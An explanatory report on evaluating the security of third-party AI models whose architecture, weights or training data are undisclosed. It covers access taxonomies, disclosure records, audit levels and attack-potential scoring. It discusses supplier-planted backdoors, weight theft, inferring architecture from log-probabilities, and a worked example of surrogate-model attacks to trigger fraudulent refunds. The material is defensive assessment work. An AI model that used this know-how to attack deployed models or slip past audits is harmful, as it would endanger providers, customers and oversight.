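# Evaluating the security of a third-party AI model when its architecture, parameters or training data are partly or wholly unknown

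## What an assessor can know about another organisation's model

Evaluating the security of a third-party AI model means judging how someone could attack a model that another organisation built, and what harm would follow. The assessor may be a company about to buy the model, a regulator or a hired laboratory. The provider is the organisation that built the model or serves it. As in other security work, the assessor draws up a reasoned list of who could attack the system, how, and with what effect, and uses this threat analysis to choose tests and protections. The particular difficulty here is that the provider holds most of the facts. It may withhold the model's architecture, parameters or training data, and may let the assessor only send in text and read the reply.

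### Architecture, parameters and training data

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that turns one list of numbers into another. Its architecture is the design of that series, meaning the kinds, number and sizes of its layers. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers the layers use in their calculations. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over a very large body of examples called the training data, until the network predicts those examples well. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine what the model does with any input. The training data shapes the weights but is not stored in them as a readable list, so someone who has all the weights still cannot look up which documents were used in training.

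Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how much architecture, parameters and training data differ in scale. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), its architecture has 48 layers, each with 128 parallel blocks called "experts", and a router picks eight of them for each piece of text. This mixture-of-experts design is now common in large models because most of the network is unused at any moment. The parameters are 30.5 billion numbers, of which 3.3 billion are used in any one step. The training data run to about 36 trillion tokens, or word-pieces, in 119 languages. A paragraph can describe the design and one disk can hold the parameters, but the data would fill a great many disks. The paper describes the data only by broad kind, such as code, science, books and synthetic text.

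### From input to text

A tokeniser first cuts the input into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The network then computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, as a candidate for the next place in the text. That score is the logit. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and its logarithm, the log-probability, is

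$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the log-probabilities about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the log-probabilities match those between the logits, because the formula subtracts the same number from each logit. Anyone who sees the log-probabilities therefore knows the logits up to an additive constant.

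The serving software then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reader of the output sees only the chosen token. In the example, the third token has a 9% chance of being drawn at random, so a reader who ran the model once would probably not know that it was possible. A reader who also received the scores would see it on the first run, with a score of −2.41, provided that the interface returned scores for at least three tokens.

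### What providers disclose

Architecture, parameters and training data are separate facts, and providers release them in different combinations.

OpenAI discloses almost nothing about GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model it released in September 2026. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is two short paragraphs on general method, with no architecture or parameter count. The card also describes the encryption and access controls that protect the stored weights. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document under the EU's AI Act, gives a little more detail. It puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest option on the form, and names a single large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. It also states that the model is not a fine-tune of an earlier one, and that GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were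 among the sources of its synthetic data. An assessor can use those last two facts, but the size range is too broad to help much.

DeepSeek V4 has open weights, but the sources of its training data are undisclosed. Its model card (DeepSeek, 2026) describes the attention layers and other design features, and gives the size of the larger version as 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. The weights are under the MIT licence, so anyone may download, run and alter them. For the main phase of training, the card has two headings, "Public Data" and "Licensed Data", but names no sources under either. DeepSeek adds that a small portion of the question-and-answer pairs for the later phase may come from user input. NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, lists the data collection method as "Undisclosed" in its own model card.

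Baidu has published much of ERNIE 5.0's design but not its weights. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts network on the scale of a trillion parameters, with under 3% of them active at a time, and explains how one router serves text, images, audio and video. Shortly before that report came out, The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.0 tops all Chinese AI models in LMArena* put the size at around 2.4 trillion parameters and noted that Baidu, unlike with earlier releases, had published no weights. The technical report's section on the main network doesn't give the number of layers or experts, so an outsider could build a similar model but not an exact copy.

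Some smaller models are fully open. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters that was released with its weights, training code, training configurations and data mixtures. Few of the models that an organisation is likely to buy come with anything comparable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, including one for a detailed description of the architecture, one for open weights and 20 for data. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data and computing power were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Part of that fall must come from changes to the index, since its indicators were rewritten and new companies were added. But six companies scored in both years lost points, including Meta, which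 lost 29, and OpenAI, which lost 14, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

Scores on the index also vary widely among providers of open-weight models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. An assessor can therefore infer very little else from the fact that a model's weights are available.

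### Perfect, limited and zero knowledge

The usual words for partial knowledge come from an older line of research, on attacks against classifiers such as spam filters and malware detectors. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, wrote an attacker's knowledge as four components:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the features that the system uses (for an image classifier, the pixels), $f$ the learning algorithm, which for a neural network includes the architecture, and $w$ the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. A hat marks a component for which the attacker has only a substitute. Under limited knowledge, the attacker typically knows the features and the algorithm but not the data or the parameters. She collects similar data and trains a surrogate model on them, so she works from $(\hat{\mathcal{D}},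 \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$. If she does not know the algorithm either, $f$ also has a hat. Under zero knowledge, she has only substitutes for all four components and works from $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$.

In this scheme, an attacker with zero knowledge works from estimates. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker who can only send queries still knows what the system is for, and so roughly what sort of data it was trained on. A network that tells animals apart must have been trained on pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes to an input could matter. Adding dead code to a malicious program, for instance, won't help it evade a detector that watches how the program behaves when it runs. Likewise, an assessor who has only a chat window for a coding model can safely assume that its training data included a great deal of public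 source code.

"Zero knowledge" here is unrelated to the zero-knowledge proof in cryptography, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The two terms can appear in the same discussion. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention zero-knowledge proofs as one possible way to give outside evaluators deeper access to a model without exposing its secrets.

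### White, grey and black boxes

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy meant to give the field common terms. It classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge but may be able to send queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

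Charnock and colleagues use the same three colours for something else, the access that a provider grants to an evaluator, and the two schemes disagree about cases that come up all the time. NIST counts an attack as black-box even when the interface returns confidence scores or logits, because the attacker still does not know how the provider built the model. Charnock and colleagues put log-probabilities and logits under grey-box, because they are a limited view of the model's internals. The schemes part again over open weights. A person who has downloaded DeepSeek V4 but knows nothing of its data fits NIST's general definition of gray-box. For Charnock and colleagues the ability to inspect activations and gradients and to retrain the model at will makes the access white-box, and information about training data is a separate matter altogether. (NIST is not fully consistent here either: in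 the section on evasion, knowledge of the architecture and parameters is enough for white-box.)

A sentence such as "we carried out black-box testing" doesn't tell the reader what access the testers had to the model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, found that researchers used the term for very different assumptions. In some studies the attacker saw only the winning label, in others the scores for the top few labels or for all of them, and in others the attacker could not query the target at all before the real attack. These differences affected results. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave an older method the kind of help that a newer rival already had, and the newer paper's claim to be better no longer held.

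It is therefore safer to name what the assessor can see and do, so the following sections use three terms for access. With text-only access, the assessor sends inputs and sees only the final output. With score access, the assessor also sees probabilities or log-probabilities for possible outputs, perhaps only for the top few tokens. With weight access, the assessor can inspect, run and modify the parameters. Some arrangements don't fit these terms neatly. For example, a provider may let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data without showing them the weights. An assessor who can do this should record it separately.

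Access to a model is also separate from knowledge of it. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists what an attacker can reach separately from what she knows. An assessor of an open-weight model has all the weights but may know nothing about the training data, while an assessor of a hosted model may have only text to work with but hold a detailed account of the data that the provider supplied in confidence.

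### The assessor's knowledge and the attacker's

Biggio and Roli, and later NIST, defined their categories to describe attackers. An assessor may know more or less about a model than an attacker does, and using the same terms for both can hide this difference. If the assessor sees only text, the evaluation is "black-box", but the attacker may still have more than black-box access. For any given fact about the model, the assessor and the attacker may both know it, only one of them may know it, or neither may.

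| | An attacker knows it | No attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor knows it | The weights of an open-weight model, which both can download | The make-up of the training data, which the provider showed the assessor in confidence |
| The assessor does not know it | The weights of a hosted model, after a theft; a hidden behaviour that a former supplier put there | A weakness that nobody has found yet |

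The lower left cell is the dangerous one, because an attacker who knows the model well is no weaker when the assessor has only a chat window. An insider at the provider may have the architecture, the weights and the data. Someone who steals the weights has everything that the provider's interface was supposed to keep from outsiders. A former supplier of data or model components may know of a flaw because it put the flaw there, and Vassilev and colleagues list suppliers among those who can tamper with a model.

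The attacker may not need to steal anything. Bitton and colleagues include an attacker who knows the exact model because the system runs on a public one. Suppose a company sells a hosted chatbot without disclosing that it runs an unmodified open-weight model. Its customers, and any assessor they hire, have text-only access. An attacker who recognises the model can download the same weights, work on her own copy unobserved for as long as she likes, and then send the hosted service a single query.

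Extra knowledge never makes the best available attack worse, since an attacker can always ignore it. So if an attacker knows everything the assessor knows and more, then at equal skill and effort the success rate the assessor measures is only a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve. Getting close to an upper bound requires testing with perfect knowledge of the model, which is why Biggio and Roli treat that setting as the worst case, and why Vassilev and colleagues give testing systems against worst-case adversaries as the main reason to study white-box attacks. An assessor without the weights cannot run those tests, but may still have to plan for an attacker who can.

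Which attackers are plausible depends on the model, its use, and how well the provider protects what it holds, so not every assessor has to assume an attacker who knows everything about the model. The encryption and access controls that OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra make theft of the weights less likely, but they offer less protection against an employee who has permission to access them.

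## Recording what is known, claimed and unknown

Before choosing tests, the assessor should record each fact about the model with its source and supporting evidence. The simplest form is a table with one line per fact. Later decisions, such as how strong an attacker to assume, depend on this record, so a mistake in it is likely to carry through the whole evaluation.

### The lines and their grades

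The record needs one line each for the base model and its origin, the architecture, the parameters, the training data, the fine-tuning data, the safety filters, the system prompt, the serving software, the version, the update policy, and what the interface returns. If the model can use tools, another line lists them.

The base model is the one whose weights the provider started from, if it did not train from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Safety filters are separate programs that screen inputs or outputs. The system prompt is text that the provider or the customer places before every user's input. The serving software runs the model and may store its weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), which can slightly change the model's behaviour.

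Each line then gets one of four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | What moves the line up |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The assessor has no answer | A written answer from the provider, or a statement in its published documents |
| Claimed | The provider has stated it without evidence | Evidence about this version, such as a configuration file or an outside laboratory's report with its method |
| Documented | The provider has supplied evidence that the assessor has not tested | The assessor repeats the check or makes an independent one |
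| Checked | The assessor has established it, and noted how and when | Nothing, but the line drops again if the model changes |

Each grade covers one narrowly worded fact. If the assessor downloads a model and its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, matches the one the provider published, the assessor has checked that the file is the provider's. The provider's account of how it trained the model goes on a separate line and is still only a claim. Similarly, a contract clause promising 30 days' notice of any change is good evidence of the provider's policy, but not that the provider has followed it.

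After reading the documents, the assessor will be able to mark most lines "claimed" and a few "documented". An assessor with access to the weights can open the files and change several more lines to "checked". For a hosted model, the assessor has to rely on queries, for instance to run statistical tests of which model is answering.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document that a provider publishes with a model, covering its purpose, test results and limits. A system card is usually longer and also covers the product around the model, including its filters. These are the best public sources for the lines on safety filters and intended use, but they often give little information about the model itself. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the four indicators for basic model information, which include size,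 architecture and any other model it derives from, though many of these companies publish model cards or technical reports. Only seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed which other models theirs depended on, so an assessor will often find nothing for the first line of the record.

Many open-weight models have no model card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier study that found cards for only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

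### What companies disclose about training data

The lines on data are usually the emptiest, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows. For the latest edition (December 2025), Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their flagship models and ten took no part. For the other six, the researchers compiled reports from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then clarify, correct or add to what they had disclosed, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. This is mildly encouraging for an assessor because it suggests that some providers will answer a direct question even if they haven't published the answer.

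Twelve of the index's indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including its five largest sources of licensed text, and the companies averaged 31% on them. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has direct access to the data, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to rebuild them. The companies averaged 15% on these five, the lowest for any topic in the index. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on these five, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored only for giving the size. IBM got full marks on both topics and was the only company to name its licensed sources.

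These scores are for models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. An assessor can use them as a guide to a company's disclosure habits but not as facts about its current model. A point on the index means only that the company disclosed something, and an assessor would record most such disclosures as "claimed".

### The EU's public summary of training content

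Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content on an official template. For many hosted models, this is now the most detailed public document about the training data. It covers every stage of training, and two of its headings are especially useful for security. Under synthetic data, the provider names other companies' models whose output it trained on. The user data heading matters because, if a provider trains on conversations with its own products, anyone with an account may be able to get text into the next model. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) had already included "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" among its review questions for Microsoft's engineers.

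Some of the gaps are deliberate. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the template balances trade secrets against the interests of copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data. Providers only have to give a broad size range, not the exact mix of sources. They give little detail on licensed data, and name other private datasets only if the public already knows of them.

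Other gaps come from how providers fill in the template. The list of scraped websites would be the most useful entry for an assessor, since an attacker who controls a website can plant text on it. The template requires the top 10% of domains by volume of content, but in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in August that no provider had listed them. Most providers named Common Crawl, a web archive that periodically releases new crawls, without giving the version, so outsiders can't work out which pages the model was trained on. Some wording was also too vague to record even as a claim. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a certain step to filter illegal content.

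Blankvoort and colleagues built the lab's grading method, which has 242 separate metrics. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek V4 has a D+ for both. Pleias, a small developer of open models, got the top grades. "Usefulness" mainly means usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. A security assessor might rank the summaries somewhat differently, but an unnamed data source helps neither the assessor nor those people. The lab also lists 46 models for which it has found no summary but which, in its preliminary view, need one.

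### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on non-binding guidance on the minimum it should contain (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The minimum elements match the record well and include the model's version, a hash of its weights, and its lineage, meaning any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned or distilled.

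An AI bill of materials may be written by someone other than the model's producer, so the assessor should check who wrote it and from what information. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an open-source generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool reads a model's page and files and copies what it finds into standard fields. Every bill had all its required fields, but these hold only the minimum needed to identify the model. The fields on limitations, responsible use and other matters specific to AI were sparse or empty. A bill generated this way is the model card in another format, so it can't raise the grade of any line above what the card would have given it.

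A signature on the bill shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but the contents may still be wrong. Erfan and colleagues describe stronger research systems, such as AIBoMGen, which generates the bill during training and signs it together with hashes of the datasets. An assessor could fairly grade a line from such a bill as "documented".

### The undisclosed base model

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer discovered this within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a local proxy and reading the model ID in an outgoing request. Cursor soon confirmed it. The Decoder's *Cursor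 quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, as saying that the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

On launch day, the base-model line for Composer 2 should have read "unknown". An assessor who wrote "Cursor" there would have overlooked that anyone can download the actual base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and practise attacks on it, and that a flaw in it might have survived Cursor's own training. That assessor would not have known to try attacks that work on Kimi K2.5, though these may well fail on Composer 2 because Cursor changed the weights a good deal.

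The intercepted ID was useful evidence, but an ID is a label someone chose, and it could have been out of date. Moonshot's statement was better evidence because a second company with direct knowledge had confirmed the fact, which is enough for "documented". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, also filled in the architecture and parameter lines. It gives the base model's size as 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active, and describes two further phases of training, first on a large dataset made up mostly of code and then by reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

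The data lines stay mostly empty even when the base model is named. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the later Composer 2.5, again gives Kimi K2.5 as the base but lists the additional pretraining as "Undisclosed". The EU summary would only partly help. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model enough to count as the provider of a new one must name the original, but describes only the data it added. The reader has to look for the rest in the original provider's summary, and the AI Accountability Lab's list has none from Moonshot.

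### Wrong versions and blank lines

An assessor can easily fill in a record from a document about a different model. The AI Accountability Lab found that Google published single summaries for broad families of models that it had trained in significantly different ways. The lab also found an OpenAI summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an assessor of Sol might be tempted to use Luna's. A summary can also be out of date, because a provider that keeps training a model has to update its summary only every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change it. In the 2025 index, six companies, including Amazon, Meta and DeepSeek, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. The assessor should therefore copy the exact version name from each document into the record and compare it with the name given in the interface or the downloaded file. If the names differ,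 the assessor should treat anything the document supports as at most a claim about the model under evaluation.

A later reader may take a blank line to mean that there was no problem. A blank beside "safety filters" could mean that the provider has none, that it has some and won't discuss them, or that the assessor forgot to ask. For this reason, the G7 guidance tells authors to write that a version is unknown if the producer gives none, and the same rule makes sense for every line. It also helps to note who could supply the answer, because a provider that licensed its base model may not know what went into it.

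The assessor still has to decide how to treat anything recorded as unknown. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) advises defenders to state and justify their security assumptions about every third-party AI component, even if they can see nothing of how it was built. Marshall and colleagues had earlier suggested assuming by default that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and whoever supplied them. That would be excessive for, say, a model that only suggests headlines, but an assessor who assumes something milder should record why.

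### The records for Model A and Model B

Two invented cases show what a filled-in record looks like. A retailer is considering Model A, a hosted customer-service model that can read customer records and issue refunds. A software company wants to run Model B, an open-weight coding model, on its own servers.

| Line | Model A (hosted) | Model B (self-hosted) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and origin | **Unknown.** The website calls the model "proprietary" | **Claimed.** The card states that the provider trained it from scratch |
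| Architecture | **Claimed.** "A transformer", with no sizes | **Checked.** The assessor read the configuration file and loaded the model |
| Parameters | **Unknown.** The provider gives no count and keeps the weights | **Checked.** The assessor has the weights, and their hash matches the published one |
| Training data | **Claimed.** The EU summary gives a size range and names Common Crawl, without a version | **Unknown.** The card has only "public and licensed data" |
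| Fine-tuning data | **Claimed.** "Customer-service dialogues", source not given | **Unknown.** The card does not mention any |
| Safety filters | **Claimed.** An outside laboratory tested them, but on the previous version | **Documented.** No separate filter; a report on this version gives the method and results of tests of its refusals |
| System prompt | **Unknown.** The retailer wrote its own, but the provider may add text ahead of it | **Checked.** The company writes it, and the downloaded files add nothing |
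| Serving software | **Unknown.** This includes any quantisation | **Checked.** The company installed it and recorded the release |
| Version | **Claimed.** The interface returns a dated version name | **Checked.** The hash identifies it |
| Update policy | **Documented.** The signed contract promises 30 days' notice | **Checked.** Nothing changes until the company installs new files |
| What the interface returns | **Checked.** Text and the five highest log-probabilities for each token | **Checked.** Everything, including logits and internal activations |
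| Tools | **Checked.** Reads customer records and issues refunds | **Checked.** Reads and writes files in the company's code repositories |

Model B has far more checked lines, but this doesn't make it the safer model. Its two data lines are still unknown. The assessor could check the base-model line by comparing Model B's weights with those of public models of the same shape, which might show that the provider did not train it from scratch after all.

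For Model A, the easiest way to improve the record is to ask the provider in writing whether it started from another organisation's weights and, if so, whose. A clear answer would move the first line only as far as "claimed", but if it names an open-weight model, the assessor can download that model and test it directly. The filter line needs a new test report on the current version, which the retailer is more likely to get before it signs the contract than after.

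## Setting the depth of the threat analysis

After filling in the record, the assessor has to set the depth of the threat analysis, meaning how many threats to examine, how strong an attacker to assume, and how directly to check each claim. Nine of the twelve lines for Model A are unknown or only claimed. This could justify a short analysis, because there is little to analyse, or a long one, because almost anything could be wrong with the model. Published frameworks contain four relevant rules for setting depth, each based on a different factor: the assessor's access, the confidence a decision needs, the consequences of a failure, or the effort an attack would take.

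### Access

The simplest rule is to do whatever analysis the evaluator's access allows. Charnock and colleagues describe in detail what that could include when testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. They propose three access levels to define "appropriate" in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

At AL1, evaluators send queries and read the replies and the reasoning text the model produces before answering. They also get a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and can switch the safety filters on and off. The provider tells them the system prompt, the model's tools, the topics it excluded from the training data and how well the filters perform. Charnock and colleagues think this access might be suitable for a minor update, or for a new model that poses little risk of large-scale harm.

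AL2 adds log-probabilities, the filters' responses, control over how the software picks tokens, and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data. It might suit a model significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 adds the network's internal values, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the provider's full internal test reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for a step change in capabilities, or when the release decision depends on the results. When they wrote, in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this kind of access on a closed model.

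An ordinary purchase doesn't fit these levels well. The retailer can get the five highest log-probabilities from Model A's interface, which is AL2 access, but it lacks most of AL1, including the ability to turn the filters on or off and to see any text the provider adds to the system prompt. The software company has AL3 access to Model B's internals but knows less about its training data than an evaluator at AL1 would. Charnock and colleagues allow for such mixtures, but they do not think one kind of access makes up for the lack of another. For example, they expect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, to be very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

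A worse problem with basing depth on access is that it lets the provider control how deep the analysis goes. A provider that wanted a light review would only have to withhold more, and the least transparent models would get the shortest analyses. Charnock and colleagues don't recommend this, and treat higher risk as a reason to give evaluators more access. Their access levels are a good way to describe what an assessor was able to test, but not to decide what needed testing.

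### Confidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from how sure the people relying on an audit need to be. Its four AI Assurance Levels apply to both individual models and whole AI companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions. For each level, the paper describes what the auditors would still be taking on trust.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they take on trust |
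|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system, typically for a few weeks, through its interface and with a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Work for months with partial access to the model's internals, repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them |
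| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models, data and records | That the monitoring works as intended, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, in several independent teams, and check the hardware for tampering | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or to break well-studied cryptography |

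Brundage and colleagues think a lower level can be enough when a mistaken audit would do less damage, but would use a higher one for the most worrying risks or where a company has strong incentives to cut corners. Cost also matters. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels, which were not yet feasible when they wrote, several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, but otherwise leave open which level a given system needs.

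This is a better starting point than access, because a provider can't lower the required level by withholding information. If it refuses to provide what AAL-2 requires, the auditors can't reach an AAL-2 conclusion. The last column of the table is also useful in much smaller evaluations. For example, a retailer's assessor could write beside each result for Model A that it depends on the version name in the interface being accurate.

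But the levels are of limited use to a customer. A retailer cannot order a million-dollar audit of its supplier, and even an excellent audit of Model A's provider would not cover what the retailer does with the model, such as handling refunds. Brundage and colleagues warn about "abstraction errors", in which someone draws a conclusion about a whole system after examining one part. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when an agent uses it to chain together several tool calls.

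### Consequence

Banks have long used models they cannot inspect, such as credit scores and pricing models bought from vendors who treat the method as a trade secret. On 17 April 2026 three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, ties the rigour of oversight to a model's "materiality", which depends on the model's purpose and on how much the bank's decisions rely on its output (measured, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio it affects). For an immaterial model, it may be enough to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more material. A material model warrants more comprehensive and rigorous oversight.

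The agencies accept that a vendor may not hand over the code, data or methodology, but state that the same principles apply. The bank therefore needs to know just as much about the model, although the methods available to it are different. It should try to understand the vendor's design and development data, and compare the model's outputs with what later happened. If it has to use a model before validation is complete, it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, and might restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

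There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this guidance. It is not binding, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore both Model A and Model B. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, repeats this exclusion in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). Finally, the guidance deals mainly with model errors, whereas a security assessor also has to consider people who want those errors to happen. A bank may be able to tolerate a credit model that makes a bad decision once in a thousand cases, but the average error rate is no longer very reassuring if an attacker can find that one case and submit it every day.

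The gap for generative AI has since narrowed. In November 2026 the OCC announced a framework for its bank examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US administration's current term for AI. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use of AI by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

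This framework doesn't bind banks either, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm lists factors that a bank might consider, including reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the system's permissions. It also lists provenance and explainability, which concern what is known about the model, so a model could get a higher risk class because its origin is unknown. It seems clearer to assess the possible harm separately from what is known about the model. A wrongful refund costs the retailer the same whether or not anyone knows who trained Model A's base model, but the missing fact affects how many ways an attacker might cause that refund.

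Consequence therefore tells an assessor how much work a system deserves, but not which threats to spend it on.

### The attacker's effort

Under the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the developer chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis according to the attackers the product should resist. Evaluators give each attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to the product and equipment it requires. The total, called the "attack potential", is basic up to 9 points, enhanced-basic from 10 to 13, moderate from 14 to 19, high from 20 to 24, and beyond high at 25 or more. At the strictest level, the product fails if any attack worth fewer than 25 points succeeds.

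The evaluators themselves do more work at higher levels. At the two lowest levels, they need to know only the flaws published in sources such as security mailing lists and bulletins. From the third level up, they also search conference papers and theses. At the top two levels, they examine all the design evidence as well, following a plan they set out beforehand.

The score for knowledge rises with the secrecy of the information the attacker needs. Public information adds 0 points, information that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement adds 3, information confined to particular teams inside the company adds 7, and information that only a few individuals hold adds 11. By this measure, a product is harder to attack if nobody outside the company has seen its design, which seems to suggest that a secret architecture calls for less concern.

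To see how much the secret matters, suppose an attacker wants Model A to issue refunds she isn't owed. She sets up a surrogate model with the same architecture, spends most of a month preparing messages that work on it, and then spends an afternoon trying the best ones on the retailer's service. The point values below come from the standard, but the attack and the choice of category are invented.

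| Factor | An insider tells her the architecture | She infers the architecture | The architecture has already leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One month: 4 | Two months: 7 | One month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Confined to certain teams: 7 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the product | Less than a day: 1 | Less than a day: 1 | Less than a day: 1 |
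| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **22, high** | **18, moderate** | **15, moderate** |

With credit for keeping the architecture secret, the attack scores 22, and the product would pass at every level except the strictest. Without that credit, it scores 15, and the product would fail at the two strictest levels. If only a few individuals knew the architecture, secrecy would add 11 points instead of 7, and the total of 26 would let the product pass even at the strictest level.

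The evaluator has to base the score on the least effort that would succeed, so the 22 points apply only if the attacker has no easier route. One such route is to infer details of the model from its outputs. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and anyone who buys access to Model A receives log-probabilities. In the middle column, the attacker spends an extra month on this, which adds 3 points to the total and removes 7. If she could do it within the original month, the total would fall to 15, the same as after a leak.

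A product also loses most of the credit if its developer adapted the design from a public one. The Common Criteria allows such a design 0 to 3 points, depending on how much the changes matter. Cursor's Composer 2, which has an open-weight base model, might score in that range.

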